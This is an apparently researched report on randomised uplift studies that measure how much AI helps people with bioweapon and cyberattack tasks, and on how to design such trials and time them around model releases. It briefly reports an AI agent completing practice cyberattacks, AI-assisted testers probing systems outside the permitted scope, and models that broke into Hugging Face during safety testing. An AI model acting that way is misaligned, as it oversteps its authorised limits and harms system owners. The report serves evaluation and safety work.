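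Getting useful help from the models was probably easier in the written trial. Participants could paste questions into a chatbot, and some had experience testing language models, which may have given them an advantage. In the laboratory trial, a participant whose cells were dying had to notice the problem and then describe it, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. But greater use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, so more prompting alone may not have helped.

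The two trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over about 200 questions and problems, so a modest improvement on many of them would show up. Active Site's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks, which only nine people in the whole trial achieved. When Active Site counted smaller steps, a measure closer to Zhang and colleagues' average, its results also leaned towards a benefit.

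Physical skill and the choice of outcome probably account for most of the difference, but neither trial varied one factor while holding the others fixed. A future trial could give the same people written questions about a procedure and then have them carry it out. This would show how much of the benefit seen in written answers is lost in laboratory work.

### Few trials take place in a laboratory

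By mid-2026, at least nine published studies had compared people with and without a language model on biology tasks. Seven used questions, predictions or written plans. The other two, Active Site's trial and a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, took place in a laboratory. Written trials are more common partly because they cost less, as they need no equipment, safety training or biological materials.

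Both laboratory studies recruited novices. Developers and other researchers have tested people with PhDs, but only on written work. No published trial had measured how much AI helps an experienced biologist at the bench. This gap is serious because experienced people already have the manual skills that novices lack, and they are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. A small effect among novices therefore doesn't imply a small effect among the people closest to being able to do harm.

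### Trials of cyberattack skills

In the RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, from September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants were novices and technical people below the level of an expert attacker. They had eight hours to attempt practice attacks, each consisting of a chain of questions.

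Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so those results cannot distinguish a useless model from a moderately helpful one. Active Site's trial had a similar problem because few people completed its core tasks.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. Active Site similarly found that AI helped people start tasks. Among participants who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed, so they do not compare the full randomised groups.

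Safeguards affected the result. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured roughly what an ordinary user of a public product could achieve in 2025. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

RAND soon tested newer systems on the same attacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, with models available in April 2026. The agent completed every attack in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

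This follow-up is strong evidence that the trial's result was out of date, although it was not an uplift study. Nearly everyone with a 2025 chatbot had failed at the harder attacks, but now a user mainly needed to be able to install the software. But the practice systems had no active defenders, so success against them doesn't show that a novice could break into a well-defended company.

The pace of progress makes such a reversal less surprising. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the UK institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have nearly quadrupled between the start of the RAND trial and the publication of its results in late May.

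A smaller trial from November 2026 studied penetration testers, who test the security of networks with the owner's permission. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 participants by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have AI. In a trial this small, pairing makes the arms more alike than simple random assignment usually would. Everyone had eight hours to look for weaknesses in an identical practice network. The AI arm used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

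Participants with AI reported more valid weaknesses and found them on more machines, although the highest scorer worked without AI. Those with AI also tested systems outside the permitted area much more often, which a count of weaknesses alone would not have shown.

Working alone, the DeepSeek agent did not break into any of the network's internal machines. In RAND's follow-up, by contrast, an agent succeeded at attacks that people with chatbots could not complete. The two tests used different models and networks, and Yu and colleagues describe only one run without a person. The differing results are a reason to test people with AI, people without it, and the AI alone on the same task.

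### Persuasion needs a different comparison

Researchers have also run randomised experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues published one in *Science* in December 2025, titled *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cites it as an example of how experiments with people can produce results that benchmarks would not predict.

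An experiment that assigns voters to talk to a chatbot measures the effect on an audience, as the Cornell survey of GPT-2's readers did, not the uplift for a campaigner. Such an experiment is more relevant to a product that could hold thousands of conversations by itself, while an uplift study is more relevant to a product that helps people write speeches or leaflets.

### What a developer could have learned at the time

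Active Site's trial came too late to inform the release of the models it tested. Most were already public when it began, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. For later releases, the trial provided a baseline and a correction to expert opinion. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. A developer that relied on such predictions in 2025 would have greatly overestimated AI's effect.

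In February 2026, a developer could reasonably have concluded that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The models could still have been harmful, since the trial's confidence interval included an increase of up to 69 successes per 1,000 similar novices. The trial left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its success rates do not estimate how many people could make a weapon.

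The written trial gave developers more reason to act on safeguards. About 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers inferred this from participants' notes, and a model may have had no reason to refuse many of the questions, so the finding does not prove that the safeguards failed. But a developer about to widen access could have checked whether its own safeguards responded to the same tasks, and strengthened them if they did not.

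RAND's cyber trial would have been most useful when it ended in January 2026, because a developer could then have taken some reassurance from it about public chatbots with ordinary safeguards. By the time the report appeared in May, using it to justify releasing a new agent would have been a mistake. The trial by Yu and colleagues is more practical for a developer planning vetted access. Checking a tester's identity does not keep the tester within the permitted area, so the developer could also set technical limits on which systems the agent can access.

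Both biology trials also let participants use models from several companies, so the results show the effect of having AI at all rather than the effect of any one model. If rival models are already public, a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it adds to them. Measuring that requires a control arm with access to the existing models, as well as one with only the internet.

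## What guidance exists for designing and reporting uplift studies?

Researchers planning an uplift study can find advice on almost every part of its design, but the field has no agreed standard. The most detailed guidance dates from May 2026, and nobody has yet tested whether following it makes studies better. Most of medicine's older rules for reporting trials also suit uplift studies. There is far less advice on when in a staged rollout to run a study or what a developer should do with the result.

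### The first guidance for uplift studies

In May 2025, RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It covers both benchmarks and uplift studies, and borrows from fields with a longer history of experiments, such as psychology, economics and biology. The suggestions cover the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation. RAND wrote them for developers with duties under the EU's AI Act, outside evaluators, policymakers and academics. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes the document as a checklist whose advice includes registering the analysis in advance, specifying how the model was prompted and how much computing power was allowed, and providing baseline scores for comparison.

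RAND called the suggestions preliminary, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, now refers evaluators to them. The network's *Best Practice* of July 2026 covers only automated tests of models, not uplift studies or the interpretation of results, and points readers to RAND for the design of uplift studies.

Some of the network's advice still applies to uplift studies. Evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they choose one. They should also take care with elicitation, which means using skilled prompting, tools or training to get a model's best performance. In an uplift study, researchers must decide how much elicitation to do for the participants, because giving novices a well-prepared system measures something different from giving them a plain chatbot.

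In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also published the technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which Paskov and colleagues cite for its account of the method.

### What practitioners find difficult

Many uplift studies remain unpublished, and published ones often omit the problems that arose. Paskov and colleagues therefore interviewed people who had run such studies. They approached 53 experts in July and August 2025, and 16 agreed to take part. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which nine were public, four were under review and three would probably stay private. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven were about misuse.

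Only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company, so the findings reflect independent research better than they reflect developers' own trials, which are most likely to inform a release. The researchers sorted the experts' comments into nine challenges and nine solutions.

| Challenge | Why it is difficult | Proposed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A trial can test only some of the routes to a real outcome | Shared libraries of tasks |
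| Control arm | Many everyday tools already include AI | Conventions for choosing controls and baselines |
| Recruitment | Real attackers won't volunteer, and professionals' time is expensive | Natural experiments, such as phased rollouts; AI-assisted research methods |
| Skill with AI | People differ in how well they use AI, and they improve | Measuring this skill, or training everyone first |
| Changing models | The developer may update the model during the study | Fixed snapshots of the model |
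| Contamination and spillover | People in the control arm use AI, or pick up ideas from those who have it | Monitoring, physical separation, restricted laptops |
| Expectations | Participants know whether they have AI | Statistical analysis after the trial |
| Documentation | Commercial and security concerns keep methods secret | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for approved readers |
| Interpretation | Results date as models and users change | Any of the above except AI-assisted methods |

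"AI-assisted research methods" here includes using AI agents in place of people in a pilot, which can cheaply reveal a badly designed task. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may not behave like people and should not replace them in the trial itself.

The researchers judged that the problem of models changing had the least precedent in other kinds of trial. One expert described a public model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the team could no longer get the earlier version. Outside researchers can't solve this alone, because only the developer can promise to keep a version unchanged. Participants' expectations are also hard to deal with. A drug trial can give the control arm a placebo, but people generally know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Not telling graders which arm each participant was in helps, but participants may still try harder or give up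 because of what they expect from AI.

The table lists solutions that experienced people would start with. Paskov and colleagues collected them from interviews and did not test whether they work. Several also depend on organisations cooperating. For example, a task library is of little use if each company keeps its own.

### Thirty-three guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives instructions for addressing problems like these. It draws on standards from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Its authors came from several universities and the AI Standards Lab, and worked through a research mentoring programme.

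The paper starts from construct, internal and external validity, and adds two further principles. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough for the claim. The other principle, transparency, repeatability and verification, concerns whether outsiders can see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it. The 33 guidelines apply these five principles to each phase of a study. Eight of them would change many existing trials:

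- **Main outcome:** Choose one before the trial, and match it to the type of deployment decision that the trial will inform.
- **Mechanism:** State how AI should help people, and how it might fail to, for example because they don't use it.
- **Randomisation:** Measure participants' expertise and skill with AI first. In trials with fewer than 500 people, randomise within groups of similar participants.
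- **Interface:** Give both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm.
- **Compliance:** Track who actually uses AI, for example with activity logs or screen recordings.
- **Grading:** Hide the arms from graders, and measure how closely the graders agree.
- **Stopping rules:** Decide in advance what would pause or end the trial.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Disclose any support from the company whose product is under test, including free access.

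The paper also offers a template sentence for results, which names the people, task, type of access, effect, comparison and period. For the invented trial of break-ins to a practice network, the sentence might read: "Among volunteers attacking a practice network, assignment to the model caused an estimated change of 8 percentage points in the success rate (95% confidence interval −6 to 22), compared with internet search alone, over one day." The template also requires a statement of how far the result generalises. Readers can quickly find what a developer's report is missing by checking it against the template.

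The framework has had no pilot and no systematic review by the research community. The paper recommends both before anyone uses it to design studies or inform policy. The framework is also demanding, which is an obstacle for a developer with only a few weeks before a release. The paper considers a lighter version but warns that the guidelines depend on one another, so dropping some would weaken the rest.

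### How strong should the evidence be?

*Principles and Guidelines* sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which is stricter than the 0.05 most fields accept. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. The authors worry that false alarms would set bad precedents in a young field.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, put more weight on avoiding missed dangers. They keep the usual 0.05 significance threshold but recommend 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, rather than the 80% many researchers accept. They also recommend lighter statistical corrections for testing many outcomes, because these corrections can hide real risks.

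Both proposals require more participants. Suppose that 12% of the control arm would break into the practice network, as in the invented trial. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives these approximate numbers:

| Standard of evidence | People per arm to detect a rise to 20% | People per arm to detect a rise to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, 80% power | 330 | 65 |
| p below 0.005, 80% power | 550 | 110 |
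| p below 0.05, 95% power | 540 | 105 |
| p below 0.005, 95% power | 820 | 160 |

The invented trial has 50 people per arm, fewer than any figure in the table. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another requires even more people, roughly four times as many according to *Principles and Guidelines*.

Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions about harmful uplift, because missing a real effect may put a dangerous product in public hands, which is worse than delaying a product over a false alarm. The stricter threshold makes more sense for a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain. The two approaches can be reconciled in practice, because *Principles and Guidelines* treats p-values as a scale from "suggestive" to "very strong", and a developer could reasonably add safeguards in response to a suggestive result.

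Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests for trials that find no significant effect. Researchers choose in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. The result depends heavily on the limit they choose. The confidence interval in Active Site's laboratory trial reached 6.9 percentage points, so the trial would have supported a claim that AI added less than 10 points if the researchers had set that limit beforehand, but not a claim that it added less than 5.

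The paper's preferred measure, performance with AI divided by performance without it, is less convincing. The paper gives a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting, but a fivefold increase in the success rate is impossible if more than a fifth of the control arm succeeds. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that AI has made a new capability possible. But if a trial with equal arms has only one success, that success would fall in the AI arm half the time by chance alone. Reporting the risk difference and its confidence interval alongside the ratio would prevent both misreadings.

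### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can run a large human trial for every new model, so they propose forecasting the results. Researchers would use data from past trials to fit an equation that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. A developer would enter a new model's scores to get an estimate, and would need human trials only for spot checks or when the estimate passed a set limit. Biology and cybersecurity would have separate equations.

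The idea is attractive because benchmarks are inexpensive, but there is little data to build it on. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, only five of which reported enough results to calculate a ratio. The ratios also vary between studies of the same model. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, while a later Anthropic report gave a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task. An equation fitted to such figures might mostly reflect differences between the studies.

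A forecast could also fail when it is most needed. For example, AI agents made the result of RAND's cyber trial out of date within months, and an equation fitted to people using chatbots would have had no data on users handing whole tasks to an agent. Forecasts could help a developer choose which models to test with people, but they are not yet good enough to replace a trial.

The paper's other main proposal is more practical. Every study should include the AI working alone, as well as people with and without it.

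### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have two widely used checklists for trials. SPIRIT covers the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial begins. CONSORT covers the report they write afterwards, including how they assigned people to arms, how many dropped out and what happened in each arm. Comparing the protocol with the report shows whether the researchers changed their main outcome after seeing the data.

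Some developers' studies would have been much easier to judge if their reports had followed CONSORT. For example, Anthropic did not report how it assigned biologists to groups in its virology trial for Mythos Preview or how the internet-only group scored, and CONSORT calls for both.

Each checklist has an extension for medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. SPIRIT-AI requires a plan for handling updates. But *Principles and Guidelines* points out that both assume a medical setting and a product that stays largely the same. They give researchers little help describing a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, or a control group whose members can open a rival product in another browser tab.

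*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, not uplift studies, but an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Several of the criteria would suit uplift studies with little change. Under these, a report should state which safeguards were active during testing, which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, whether staff disagreed about what the results meant, and how long the safety team had to consider the results before deployment.

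*Principles and Guidelines* recommends placing data, study materials and AI prompts in public repositories, but for a weapons trial this could give useful instructions to people who would misuse them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* handles such cases better by having the developer leave the sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a national AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose that national institutes keep a secure register of study plans.

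### Guidance for useful products

Most of the guidance so far has dangerous abilities in mind. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) is for organisations that build products such as maths tutors and advice services for farmers in low- and middle-income countries. Thirty experts contributed to it. The playbook divides evaluation into four levels:

1. Does the AI system perform as intended?
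2. Do people use the product and keep using it?
3. Does it change what they think, feel or do?
4. Does it improve their lives, for example their health, learning or income?

The fourth level comes closest to an uplift study because it compares people who have the product with people who don't. For this level, the playbook recommends testing a single frozen version or a small number of versions, and keeping a hold-out group that goes without the product while others receive it. Unlike the 33 guidelines, the playbook also gives a minimum set of tests at each level for organisations with few resources.

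The levels help prevent exaggerated claims. A tutoring app may have many loyal users who learn nothing from it, so a developer can't infer results at the fourth level from results at the second.

Trials of useful products also lag behind new models. According to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), planned AI trials in economics last an average of 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of leading models. The note calls for best practices that would keep a trial's results useful across models, which it describes as a neglected question. It also suggests adding an arm with a cheaper version of the product that an organisation could afford to offer widely. A trial of only the best version might measure a benefit that most users would never receive.

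### A protocol for one study

The guidance is easier to assess when applied to a single case. Suppose the developer in the invented example has given its new model to vetted partners and is considering a public release. It decides to repeat the practice-network trial with a better design. Other companies' models are already public, so the trial needs a second control arm. A protocol that combined the main recommendations would state the following:

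| Item | What the protocol would state |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open the model to the public with its current safeguards, who decides, and when |
| Participants | 360 adults who have never worked in computer security, and how they may differ from real attackers |
| Arms | 120 people with the new model, 120 with AI models that are already public, and 120 with internet search only |
| AI alone | Ten runs in which the new model attacks the network without a participant |
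| Model | The exact snapshot, its tools and instructions, and which safeguards are on |
| Preparation | Two hours of training in using AI for everyone |
| Task | One day to break into the practice network, and which kinds of real attack this leaves out |
| Assignment | By computer, within groups of similar skill, after a short test |
| Main outcome | The share of people who reach a target machine, compared between the new model and the public ones |
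| Other outcomes | Steps completed, time taken, and attempts to attack anything outside the network |
| Sample size | Enough for 95% power to detect a rise from 12% to 32%, with some allowance for problems |
| Contamination | Laptops that log activity and block other AI tools, and how the analysis treats people who break the rules |
| Analysis | Everyone counted in their assigned arm; risk difference, risk ratio and confidence intervals; the largest effect that would count as harmless |
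| Stopping rules | For example, a pause if anyone attacks a real system |
| Ethics | Approval from an ethics board, and what participants agree to |
| Reporting | What the public will see, what an outside body will see, and who paid |
| Consequences | Which results would lead the developer to widen, hold or narrow access |

The internet-only arm is there because the public models keep improving. If each new model adds only a little uplift over the last, a developer that compares only consecutive models may never notice how much the total has risen. One expert RAND interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

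The guidance supplies reasonable entries for every row except the last, which lists the consequences. It supports writing these down in advance, but the developer would have to choose them.

### When to run a study, and what result should matter

A developer that is releasing a product in stages also needs to know which stage should wait for a study, and what result should change access. The four stages in RAND's suggestions are stages of an evaluation, so they don't correspond to steps in a release. Six other documents compare as follows:

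| Document | When to run an uplift study | What result should change access |
|---|---|---|
| *Principles and Guidelines* | No stage given | None given, but the main outcome must suit the type of deployment decision |
| Paskov and colleagues | No stage given, though phased rollouts could serve as experiments | None given |
| International network | Uplift studies out of scope | Interpretation out of scope |
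| Vaccaro and colleagues | Before deployment, for the most important risks | Regulators should set limits; the paper sets none |
| Center for Global Development's playbook | No release stage given for trials with people | Teams set their own pass mark, for tests of the AI system only |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | No stage given, but developers report how long they had to consider results | Developers state their own conditions |

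None of the six connects a study to a particular rollout step, such as the move from vetted partners to the public. None gives a result at which a developer should widen, hold or withdraw access, partly because that depends on more than the study's method. A rise of five percentage points matters more if millions of people will have the product, or if a single success could kill thousands.

The few numbers in the guidance are illustrations, and borrowing them would be risky. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample report in which an imaginary developer lists five warning signs, including an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. Three of the five would move the model into a higher risk category. None of the largest trials found an average effect of that size. Even the written biology trial, where novices with AI beat experts on several tests, fell short of the fivefold increase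 that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew lessons from the laboratory trial (METR, 2026). It advised companies to think ahead about which results should trigger safeguards, and to develop those safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

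## How can a controlled trial fit a release schedule?

A trial whose task takes a day or two can fit into the weeks before a release, but a laboratory trial lasting months usually can't. One proposal is to run the long trials on their own schedule, about twice a year, and use the results to correct earlier releases, which works only if the developer can still change them.

### Weeks for testing, months for trials

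Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author on the paper about Active Site's laboratory trial, said in February 2026 that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. The trial's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and the whole project took four people more than a year.

Outside testers also get little time. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to compile the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed, then spot-checked the results. The table compares three of these periods with the time that releases and trials have taken.

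| Activity | Duration |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026 | 3 working days |
| Tests of GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in 2026 | 8 days |
| METR's tests of GPT-5 in 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview's move from internal use to partners | 6 weeks |
| Participants' work in Anthropic's virology protocol trial | 3 days |
| Participants' work in Active Site's trial | 8 weeks |
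| Active Site's whole project | More than a year |

Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. The European code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods. That is enough for a trial with a one-day task, but half the time Active Site's participants needed.

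Usage caps are another obstacle. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its cap. Participants in Active Site's AI arm each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 1,800 in total if all 77 attended. A developer that wants a trial before release therefore has to provide enough capacity as well as enough time.

If a trial as long as Active Site's had started on 24 February 2026, the first day of wide internal use of Mythos Preview, its last session would have fallen on 22 April. That is 15 days after Anthropic announced the model and its release to partners, and the researchers would still have had to analyse the data.

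New models may also appear during a long trial. Righetti counted four launches of leading models during Active Site's trial. The AI arm received two of them, GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in that arm received each model at the same time, so the comparison between the arms remained fair. But a trial like this measures the effect of a changing system, as Paskov and colleagues explain.

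Better preparation could make a trial harder to fit into a release schedule. Active Site chose its sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were about 6%, so a trial of that size could not reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of completion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests larger pilots or longer trials in future, and either would take more time.

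### Large trials twice a year

Righetti accepts that developers can't run a large trial for every model. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps twice a year at first, each covering several models. Developers would still run quick benchmarks before every release, and the trials would test whether those benchmarks predict what people can do with the models.

Suppose a trial finds little uplift from models that score about 60% on a virology benchmark. The result probably applies to a new model that scores 62%, but developers would need to be more cautious with one that scores 85% until the next trial. After several trials, they could see whether uplift rises with benchmark scores. Two trials a year would give only four data points in two years, so any estimate of the relationship would still be rough. The benchmark would also need to be hard enough that better models keep scoring higher.

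The delay could still be long. If an eight-week trial starts every 26 weeks, a developer could wait up to 34 weeks after releasing a model for the next trial to end. The average wait would be 21 weeks if releases were spread evenly. Active Site took six months to publish after its trial, so developers would need preliminary results much sooner. In the 34 weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced three more pairs of models. At that pace, many results would concern a model that the developer had already replaced, though developers could still use them to guide the safeguards on its successors.

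Some developers already publish reports that could include trial results. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a separate risk report covering all its models, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Results from a twice-yearly trial could go into about every second risk report. Anthropic also said in April that it was supporting longer studies of how laboratory skills and unwritten know-how affect biological risk.

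Righetti does not think money is the main barrier. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Of two leading biology benchmarks, he says LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but this advantage is shrinking because benchmarks now become too easy within months. AI companies could share the cost of trials, or national institutes could run them.

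Skilled staff are harder to find, especially people who can manage a complicated operation. Active Site's team had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker, now that researchers have learned how to run them. A team that needs more than a year for each trial can't deliver two a year, so either trials would have to get quicker or several teams would have to work on overlapping schedules.

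He also argues that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true if people in a single AI arm can choose among several models, as they could in Active Site's trial. But measuring each model's effect separately requires an arm for each, which at Active Site's planned size would mean about 75 more people per model.

### Safeguards before the result

Righetti's proposal depends on developers having safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. He estimates that recent classifiers for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that started building safeguards only after an alarming result would have to withdraw the model or keep it available without them until they were ready.

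Fable 5 is a useful example, although Anthropic was not following a schedule of trials. The model launched with a broad block on biology questions, and Anthropic says waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still not usable for professional biology research.

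Launching with strict safeguards and then relaxing them has a clear advantage for a developer that is waiting for evidence. Safeguards that are too strict mainly burden legitimate users, and the developer can remove that burden later, whereas safeguards that are too loose may allow an attack that harms people. Strict safeguards at launch are therefore a reasonable default where the possible harm is catastrophic, but they are harder to justify for a product whose worst likely effect is to waste its users' time.

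### Continuous and platform trials

Righetti briefly suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when developers need constant evidence. It would recruit new participants as new models come out. Medicine has a close equivalent, the platform trial, in which researchers add and drop treatments under a single protocol. Britain's RECOVERY trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19 enrolled its first patients in March 2020. By the end of June, researchers had dropped hydroxychloroquine, which did not help, and found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. They later added other treatments, such as aspirin, without setting up a new trial for each.

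A platform trial of AI would keep the same tasks, graders, laboratory and rules, and give each new model its own arm. Models tested at the same time could share a control arm. With 100 people per arm, testing three models together would take 400 people instead of 600 in three separate trials. Researchers would also learn from the first rounds how often people succeed without AI, which Active Site had to guess.

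The time a continuous trial saves depends on the task. In the invented trial of break-ins to a practice network, detecting a rise from 12% to 32% with 95% power requires about 105 people per arm. If 60 new people take part each week, half of them with the new model, the trial reaches that number in three and a half weeks. To finish in one week, all 210 people would have to take part that week. An eight-week laboratory task would still take eight weeks from the day the last participant starts, so a continuous trial would remove most of the preparation time but none of the laboratory time.

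AI would cause some problems that are less severe in medicine:

- **The control arm changes.** People become better at using AI, and search engines add more of it. Researchers should compare each model only with people who joined the control arm during the same period.
- **Participants can't repeat the task.** Every round therefore needs new people.
- **Tasks may leak.** Former participants could post solutions online, where later participants or models might find them. The researchers would need a reserve of tasks of similar difficulty.
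- **Models go out of date.** A medical trial usually drops a drug because the evidence about it is clear enough. An AI trial might drop a model because nobody uses it any more, perhaps before enough people have tried it.

Checking the results every week also raises the chance of a false alarm. The protocol should fix the number of checks in advance and set a stricter standard for the early ones. With these precautions, a platform trial seems the best option for short tasks that matter for every release, such as practice cyberattacks. Laboratory work is better suited to a large trial once or twice a year.

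### When a release can't be reversed

Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can meaningfully reverse. For example, a developer can still strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model if a trial shows the need. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

Developers can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Sharma (2026) reports in *Why Security Testing Is Delaying Claude Mythos 5 and ChatGPT 5.6* that Anthropic switched off two models on 12 June 2026, three days after launching them, because of a US export control directive. But withdrawal stops only future use. If someone obtained a workable weapons protocol in the second week after release, a trial result in week 34 would come too late. The condition should therefore cover both the release itself and the harm that could happen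 before the result.

The condition is also somewhat circular. A developer must already believe that misuse is unlikely to decide that it can wait for a trial, but the trial is partly meant to test that belief. Experts and forecasters overestimated how many of Active Site's novices would succeed with AI, so waiting for that result would have done less harm than they feared, but they may underestimate the success rate in a future trial.

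Waiting for a trial is safer when the existing safeguards work, and developers need to check that they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing on a very large scale. A developer that relies on filters while it waits should regularly send test requests through every access route to the model, including those for contractors.

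Some harm can occur before anyone outside the company has access. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests before public release are not enough to manage AI risk. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". A week before his post, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing.

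An uplift study would not have revealed that danger, because the models acted without anyone asking for help with an attack. For this kind of risk, developers need automated tests, monitoring and secure test environments before internal use begins. Human trials are still useful for measuring what people could do with the model.

The condition never holds for downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall them. It can't recall stolen weights either, so a developer with weak security should not count on reversing even a hosted release.

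### A trial for each stage

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk management standards treat deployment as a repeated decision. Developers should reassess the risk after adding safeguards, and halt or recall a model whose risk is still unacceptable. The plan below applies that principle to uplift studies. It combines current practice with the proposals discussed so far. It is not a published protocol, and its durations are estimates.

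| Stage | Question for the trial | Participants | Safeguards | Time | Decision it can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What could people do with the unrestricted model? | Recruited novices and specialists in a closed setting; staff for useful work | Off | 2–6 weeks | Whether partners get access, and which safeguards to build |
| Vetted partners | How much does the model help professionals, and what can novices do over a longer period? | Partners' staff for useful work; recruited people in a closed setting for harmful tasks | As partners have them, with a separate unrestricted arm for harmful tasks | 1–3 months | Whether to open the model to the public, and with which safeguards |
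| Limited public access | Does the finished product help ordinary users? | Members of the public; recruited people for harmful tasks | On | 2–8 weeks | Whether to admit everyone, hold numbers down or change the product |
| General availability | How does the effect change as people learn and new tools appear? | New recruits in each round | On, with a separate unrestricted arm for harmful tasks | Every six months, or continuously | Whether to tighten, loosen or withdraw access |
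| Downloadable weights | What could people do after removing the safeguards and adapting the model? | Novices and specialists, with help from people skilled at adapting models | Off | As long as the task requires, before publication | Whether to publish the weights |

A trial can fit into the internal-use stage only if the researchers prepare it before the model is ready. They can obtain ethics approval, recruit participants and pilot the task with an older model. A trial of a one-day task might then need two weeks of sessions and another week or two for grading. Participants can use an early snapshot of the model, as they did in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview. Safeguards should be off because the trial has to measure the uplift they must prevent.

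A trial's result can affect more than the next release, since Anthropic says its risk assessments also inform whether and how to continue training a model. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how developers decide on internal use, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a trial at this stage changes anything. A check as short as the 24-hour review before Mythos Preview's internal release has to rely on faster tests, because no human trial could fit into it.

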